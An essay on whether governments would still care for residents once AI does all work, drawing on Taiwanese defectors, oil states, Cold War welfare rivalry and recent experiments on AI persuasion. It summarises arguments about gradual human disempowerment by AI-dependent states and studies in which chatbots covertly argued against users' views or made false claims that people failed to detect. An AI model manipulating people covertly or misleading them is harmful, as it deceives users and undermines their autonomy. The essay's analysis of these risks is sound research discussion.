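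Taiwan's enthusiasm for defectors has almost disappeared. In 1962 half a million people welcomed a defecting pilot there. In June 2024 Ruan Fangyong, a former Chinese naval officer, drove a speedboat across the strait and up the river towards Taipei. He said he had got into trouble for criticising the Chinese government. Taiwanese officials worried that China had sent him to test their coastal defences. A court gave him eight months in prison for entering illegally. Taiwan has no refugee law and little reason to encourage arrivals, some of whom might be spies, from a country with sixty times its population.

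China, by contrast, invites ordinary Taiwanese to move. In September 2023 it published a plan to make Fujian province, opposite Taiwan, a zone of "integrated development". The plan encourages Taiwanese to study, work and buy homes there, and promises them easier access to public services. Under Taiwan's law, citizens who register as residents of the mainland lose their household registration in Taiwan, and with it the right to vote.

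Beijing wanted Taiwanese investment and engineers, but it also addressed the offer to students and families, even though it had no general need for more workers. Official urban youth unemployment had reached a record 21.3% in June 2023. Every Taiwanese who settles in Fujian helps Beijing argue that the two sides are one country, and because it already claims all Taiwanese as citizens, it could hardly limit how many came. Few seem to have been persuaded. Taiwan's statistics office counted about 217,000 Taiwanese working in China in 2023, roughly half as many as ten years earlier.

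## Would governments compete for residents they do not need once AI does the work?

If AI systems came to do nearly all jobs better and more cheaply than people, no government would need anyone's labour. Each would have to decide whether it wanted residents for some other reason, as China seems to want Taiwanese families in Fujian. No such economy has ever existed, so any answer takes several steps of inference from the nearest evidence, which comes from oil states, what Cold War rivalry did for people who never moved, and recent experiments on AI persuasion.

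### Why governments might stop looking after people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could lose control of their societies without machines suddenly seizing power. Citizens influence a state partly by voting and partly because the state depends on them for taxes, staff and soldiers. If AI supplied all of these, a government would lose much less by ignoring its citizens, and AI surveillance would make it easier to control anyone who objected. David Duvenaud, a co-author, calls liberal democracy a historical "aberration" in a podcast that Wilbin summarises. He thinks it arose because states needed educated, free citizens to compete economically and militarily.

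Drago and Laine (2025), in *The Intelligence Curse*, make a similar argument by analogy with the "resource curse", the tendency of countries rich in oil or minerals to have slower growth and more poverty. A government that depends on taxes from a varied economy earns more when its people are more productive, so it has a reason to build schools and run honest courts, while a government that depends on oil can neglect both. Drago and Laine expect governments that depend on taxes from AI companies to behave like the oil-funded ones. In 2022, corporate taxes made up 11.5% of government revenue in the average country in the OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies. Saudi Arabia gets about 75% of its revenue from oil. Drago and Laine write that if OECD tax systems start to look more like Saudi Arabia's, the curse has begun to take effect.

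Drago and Laine argue that even if parents always want human teachers, the state will have no financial reason to pay for schools. They also think rivalry between states would make matters worse, because a government that spent its AI revenue on an income for everyone could fall behind one that spent it on something else.

*How to Count AIs* (2026), a paper on legal liability for AI agents, replies that the remedies for this kind of disempowerment are political, since people will keep the power to vote and to regulate AI. If Duvenaud is right about where that power came from, it may not last. Bullock, Hammond and Krier (2025), in *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies*, are less sure of the outcome. They think AI as capable as people in all areas could produce a state that controls everyone, or one that loses its legitimacy to private groups with powerful AI of their own. *Why do we need social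 singularity?* (2026) notes that the scenarios of gradual disempowerment all assume uninterrupted technical progress.

### Oil states that looked after their people anyway

Some governments treat their people well without needing their taxes. Eibl and Hertog (2023), in *From Rents to Welfare*, compare Oman with Equatorial Guinea. Both countries were very poor in the 1970s, and each then had a single autocrat for decades. Each earned slightly more than $8,000 a year per person from natural resources between 1995 and 2014. In Oman, child deaths per thousand births fell from 159 in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant deaths fell from 263 to 109.

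Eibl and Hertog argue that fear leads rulers with oil money to share it widely. When an organised mass movement threatens to take over the central government, these rulers spend on schools and clinics to reduce the movement's support. Oman's rulers faced such a threat from a left-wing rebellion in the 1960s and 1970s. Comparing countries around the world, Eibl and Hertog found that in oil states that faced such a threat, secondary school enrolment over the next fifteen years was 15 percentage points higher than in oil states that did not. Separatist movements had no such effect, presumably because better public services do not satisfy people who want their own country. The effect was also absent in countries without oil, whose governments could less easily afford both soldiers and schools.

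Drago and Laine discuss the same two countries and add Norway as a case where good government was enough. Norway was a stable democracy with a capable civil service before it found oil, and its oil fund now holds more than $300,000 per inhabitant. They doubt that many countries could copy Norway.

These cases show that elections or the fear of revolt can give a government reason to look after people whose work it does not need. AI might remove the fear, since a ruler with automated police and soldiers would have less to worry about from a mass movement than the Sultan of Oman did. *Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025) argues instead that AI will make authoritarian states less secure in the long run, because AI technology moves easily across borders, no government can frighten an AI system into obedience, and automation will leave more citizens redundant and disaffected. Nobody has yet been able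 to observe which effect is larger.

### People as proof

Cold War history suggests that rivalry could also give governments a reason to look after people they do not need. China kept fighting in Korea over prisoners it had little use for, and West Germany took in East German pensioners. After AI had taken over the work, two rival governments might still claim to run the better system. Each might then want people to choose it, and treat its residents well to attract others and keep anyone from leaving. A simple rule helps to estimate whether this motive would be strong enough to matter.

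Let *E* be the economic contribution the next arrival would make, *L*(*n*) the value the government puts on the legitimacy it gains from the *n*th arrival, and *H* the cost of hosting that person. All three are in money and cover the person's whole stay. The government admits one more person as long as

*E* + *L*(*n*) ≥ *H*.

Suppose AI does all the work, so *E* is zero, and hosting each person costs the government $20,000. The first arrival is front-page news and worth $1,000,000 to the government, the second is worth half as much, and the *n*th is worth $1,000,000/*n*. The government breaks even on the fiftieth person, who is worth exactly $20,000, and stops there because the fifty-first would be worth only $19,608. It has spent $1 million on fifty people and gained about $4.5 million worth of legitimacy.

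| Invented case | Contribution (*E*) | Legitimacy gain, *L*(*n*) | Cost of hosting (*H*) | People admitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI does all the work | 0 | $1,000,000/*n* | $20,000 | 50 |
| People still do some useful work | $15,000 | $1,000,000/*n* | $20,000 | 200 |
| People cover their own cost | $20,000 | $1,000,000/*n* | $20,000 | Everyone who comes |
| AI makes hosting cheap | 0 | $1,000,000/*n* | $1,000 | 1,000 |
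| Every arrival counts equally | 0 | $25,000 | $20,000 | Everyone who comes |
| Every arrival counts equally, but for less | 0 | $15,000 | $20,000 | Nobody |

As long as residents cover their own costs, a government has no reason to stop admitting them, and their value as proof of its legitimacy hardly matters. Once AI reduces their economic contribution to zero, the government wants only a few of them, as proof. This assumes that each arrival is worth less as proof than the one before, and nobody has measured how fast that value falls. The little evidence available is mixed. *Sports Illustrated* lost interest in repeat Olympic defections, but Taiwan's rewards for pilots who defected in MiG-19s did not fall, perhaps because the flights were years apart and so stayed newsworthy.

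The result changes if the audience treats the total as a vote. Each arrival then counts as much as the last, so the government admits either everyone or nobody, depending on whether one more vote is worth the cost of hosting the voter. If all that matters is which government is ahead, the two may race each other. Suppose being ahead is worth $10 million. Either government would host up to 500 people to get ahead, and both could spend most of that sum although only one can win. Totals mattered in this way when Taiwan's foreign minister told the United Nations what share of the Chinese prisoners in Korea had rejected communism. They probably matter most when two governments claim the same people, because the numbers can then look like an election result.

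Cheaper hosting also raises the number, but the cost must fall very far before the government takes many people. If AI could build houses and treat patients so cheaply that a resident cost $1,000, the government would take 1,000 people, still a tiny fraction of those who might want to come. It would take a million only if the cost fell to one dollar each. AI may also not lower every part of the cost. If $15,000 of the original $20,000 represented the political harm of upsetting voters who dislike immigration, even free housing and medicine would raise the intake only from 50 to 66.

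### Did rivalry help people who stayed at home?

Most people never emigrate, so they would benefit from this kind of rivalry mainly if it made their own government treat them better. The historian Eric Hobsbawm thought the Cold War had done this, writing in 1990 that everything which made Western democracy worth living for, including social security and high wages, was "the result of fear" of the workers and of Soviet communism. Public social spending in eighteen rich democracies doubled from 10.6% of national income in 1960 to 21.5% in 1990, but it might have done so without the Cold War.

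Obinger and Schmitt (2011), in *Guns and Butter?*, carried out the first statistical test. They used data on sixteen Western European countries and five from the Soviet bloc (the Soviet Union, Poland, Hungary, Czechoslovakia and Bulgaria) from 1961 to 1989. Their equation was

Δ*Y* = ρ*Wy* + *X*β + ε.

Here Δ*Y* is the change in a country's social spending in a given year, as a share of its national income. *Wy* is the average change in the rival bloc, *X* stands for other influences such as economic growth and the share of old people, and ε is whatever the equation leaves unexplained. The key coefficient, ρ, measures how far a country's spending followed the other side's. It was positive and statistically significant in five of their six main versions, and larger when they compared each country's change with the rival bloc's a year earlier.

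The details are less favourable to Hobsbawm. The link was strong in the 1970s, weaker in the 1980s and absent in the 1960s, when the Cold War was at least as tense. When Obinger and Schmitt looked at Western Europe alone and allowed for more influences, they still found a strong effect in the 1970s but no clear effect over the whole period. They had expected a larger effect in countries close to the rival bloc and in Western countries with large communist parties, but did not find one in either group. Oil prices and slow growth hit both blocs in the 1970s and could have pushed up social spending in both. Their result held when they allowed for the oil crises, but it covers only five Eastern countries and leaves out East Germany, the most exposed of all, for lack of data.

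If the effect is real, competition for residents can't explain much of it. Obinger and Schmitt suggest that communist governments used social benefits partly to stop workers from "voting with their feet", but by the 1970s fences and exit visas were already keeping most people in. East Germany put economic growth ahead of social policy under Ulbricht, who lost millions of people through an open border. It became more generous under Honecker, who governed behind the Wall. East Germans could still compare their lives with those they saw on West German television, and communist leaders had reason to fear riots like those in Poland around 1970. So the rivalry seems to have affected social policy through what people at home thought and might do, even though hardly anyone moved.

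Historians have found similar motives in the West. In *The Cold War and the Welfare State in Western Europe*, Petersen, Mioni and Obinger argue that governments used social policy to secure mass loyalty against communism, and that the Cold War also affected which parties could form coalitions. A competing explanation is that modern welfare states grew out of mass warfare. A ScienceNordic article by one of the editors of *Warfare and Welfare* reports that the ways mass war affected social policy nearly always expanded it. If mass warfare is the main cause, this supports the pessimists, because a state whose drones do the fighting does not need healthy conscripts.

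### Civil rights for a foreign audience

The American civil rights reforms are a clearer case of a government worrying about how it looked. In December 1952 the Supreme Court first heard *Brown v. Board of Education*, the case in which it later ruled that states could not segregate public schools by race. According to Inkstick's *Foreign Policy Lessons from Brown v. Board of Education*, the Justice Department told the court that racial discrimination "furnishes grist for the Communist propaganda mills" and made even friendly nations doubt American democracy. Secretary of State Dean Acheson added that the damage to foreign relations was growing.

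*Desegregation as a Cold War Imperative*, by the legal historian Dudziak, opens with that brief. According to Emory Law, the brief led her to newly declassified State Department records, which described in detail how racial discrimination was hurting American foreign policy. Dudziak (2004) reports in *Brown as a Cold War Case* that many people at the time saw the 1954 ruling as a "blow to Communism" because it would help people of colour around the world believe that democracy was just.

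Her sources are good evidence of what officials said, and some of them said it in internal papers they did not expect the public to read. It is harder to tell how much their worries changed the outcome. Lawyers tell a court whatever may persuade it, and black Americans had been fighting segregation in the courts long before the Cold War. Segregationists also used the rivalry with Moscow, claiming that civil rights activists had communist ties and that racial equality would cause the discord the Soviet Union wanted. The rivalry gave the American government a reason to extend some people's rights, but it also gave the government an excuse to restrict those of others. In the same years, teachers and government workers lost their jobs over supposedly anti-American activity.

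The people who gained from *Brown* already lived in the United States, and the audience was mostly in Asia and Africa, where new states were choosing their allies. As with welfare spending, the government was competing for good opinion, and this could have an effect without anyone defecting.

### What would have to be true

Rivalry between governments would protect people whose work nobody needs only if at least one rival claimed that its system was right for everyone, or for those people. A government that claims only to defend its own nation gains little when foreigners choose it. Both Cold War blocs claimed that their systems were right for everyone, but few governments do so now. Russia's offer to admirers of "traditional values" has drawn only a small number of applicants. The United States and China compete over AI itself, but a country can win that contest with chips and power stations.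 Neither would obviously look stronger for attracting more residents.

Such competition would also require an audience whose opinion matters to those in power. In a democracy that audience is the voters, if their votes still count. In a dictatorship it has always included the police and soldiers, since a ruler they stop believing in may not last long. Automated forces would shrink that group to the few people who control the machines. Foreign opinion might matter less too, if AI made a country less dependent on trade and allies. These are inferences from how such audiences have been useful in the past, but a ruler might want admiration even if it served no purpose.

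The audience must be able to see people move. AI can make movement harder, as it does through facial-recognition cameras near the North Korean border. But a government that no longer needs workers also has less reason to hold them. East Germany let pensioners leave while trying to keep its engineers. If governments needed no one's labor, many might open their exits and hold back only people with secrets or those whose departure would be embarrassing.

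People also need somewhere to go, and this is probably the condition most likely to fail. After 1989, when Eastern Europeans became free to leave, Western governments made it harder to get in. If AI removed the need for labour everywhere, employers would no longer lobby for immigrants, and every new resident would be one more person to support. People could then be free to leave almost any country but unable to enter another. A government would lose little by treating its residents badly, since its rivals would not take them.

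AI could also make governments so rich that generosity would cost them very little. Eibl and Hertog found that oil money made it easier to pay for both security and welfare, and AI revenue might do the same on a larger scale. This weakens Drago and Laine's point that a generous state would fall behind its rivals, though it would still fall behind if the contest were close enough for every dollar to matter. Many historians think the cost of competing with the West in both weapons and welfare helped bring down the communist states.

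### Could AI persuasion replace defectors?

A government that wants people to believe in it could also try to persuade them directly, which may now cost less than hosting new residents. Under the rule above, if a $5,000 chatbot campaign could change as many minds as one more arrival, the government would have no reason to spend $20,000 on a resident who contributes nothing else, and the intake could fall from fifty to zero.

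AI is good at persuading people who agree to talk to it. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, asked people in Britain how far they agreed with a policy, had them discuss it by text with an AI or a human, and asked again. The humans included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who chose the topics and were paid to prepare for about eight hours. AI changed opinions by 4.6 percentage points more than the debaters did. This advantage vanished when the researchers limited the AI to human speed and length, so it seems to come from the amount of information AI can supply.

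Two other results matter more to a government seeking legitimacy. When the researchers contacted participants five to ten months later, the effect of the AI conversations had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, so a government would have to keep persuading people. Participants were also almost unable to tell whether they had been misled. Their sense that a persuader had made things up was almost unrelated to how many of the persuader's claims were false.

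Persuading people who have not asked for an argument is much harder. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, gave 3,160 American voters a chatbot for everyday use. For some, it quietly argued against their view of a universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject came up naturally. After eight weeks, this had changed support for a $1,500 monthly payment by about 1 percentage point, too little to distinguish from chance, although a broader measure of attitudes showed a small effect. A single openly persuasive conversation changed support by 21 points. The chatbot never mentioned the subject to four in ten people in the stealth group. People in that group were also more likely to find the chatbot biased and less willing to keep using it.

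Neither experiment measured whether people thought their government had a right to rule, and both took place in democracies. Velez and colleagues point out that a company which manipulates its users may lose them to a competitor. If a government controlled every chatbot in the country, users would have no competitor to switch to. The government could also use open persuasion in schools and workplaces, where people cannot easily end the conversation. We can only guess how well this would work. Communist governments failed to convince many of their citizens despite controlling every newspaper, though newspapers, unlike chatbots, could not answer each reader's doubts.

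A dictatorship might also decide that it has less need for people to believe in its legitimacy. Surveillance can keep people obedient without convincing them. A government that relied on it would save money on persuasion and showpiece residents, but would lose the stability that Max Weber thought belief provides, though he was describing states that depended on human officials.

### Why a real move is harder to fake

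Real defectors could also become more valuable as persuasion becomes easier to produce. When every government can make endless convincing arguments and touching videos of grateful immigrants, audiences may stop trusting any of them. They would have more reason to trust the example of someone who had actually given up a home and moved, because words can't imitate that act.

A move between countries is convincing only if the audience can confirm that it happened. Most people learn about defectors from a screen, and a government with good AI could invent a defector or dismiss a real one as fake. Hackenburg and colleagues' finding about false claims suggests that many viewers would not notice. But reporters and relatives can check on a real person, and a rival government has a strong reason to expose a fake. Outsiders can also check totals if both governments keep count, as the two German states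 did. If AI makes testimony worthless, the defectors who still convince people will probably be those who can be visited by outsiders and are free to go home if they change their minds.

AI might also change what we can learn from someone's decision to move. If nobody in either country earned a wage, nobody could leave for better pay. Residents would still need an income, though, and the government would probably have to provide it or make others do so. The gap between the two countries' payments would then replace the wage gap. Someone who moved for a larger payment could look greedy, like the pilots who collected gold in Taiwan, but she would also be judging how each government shared out what its machines produced.
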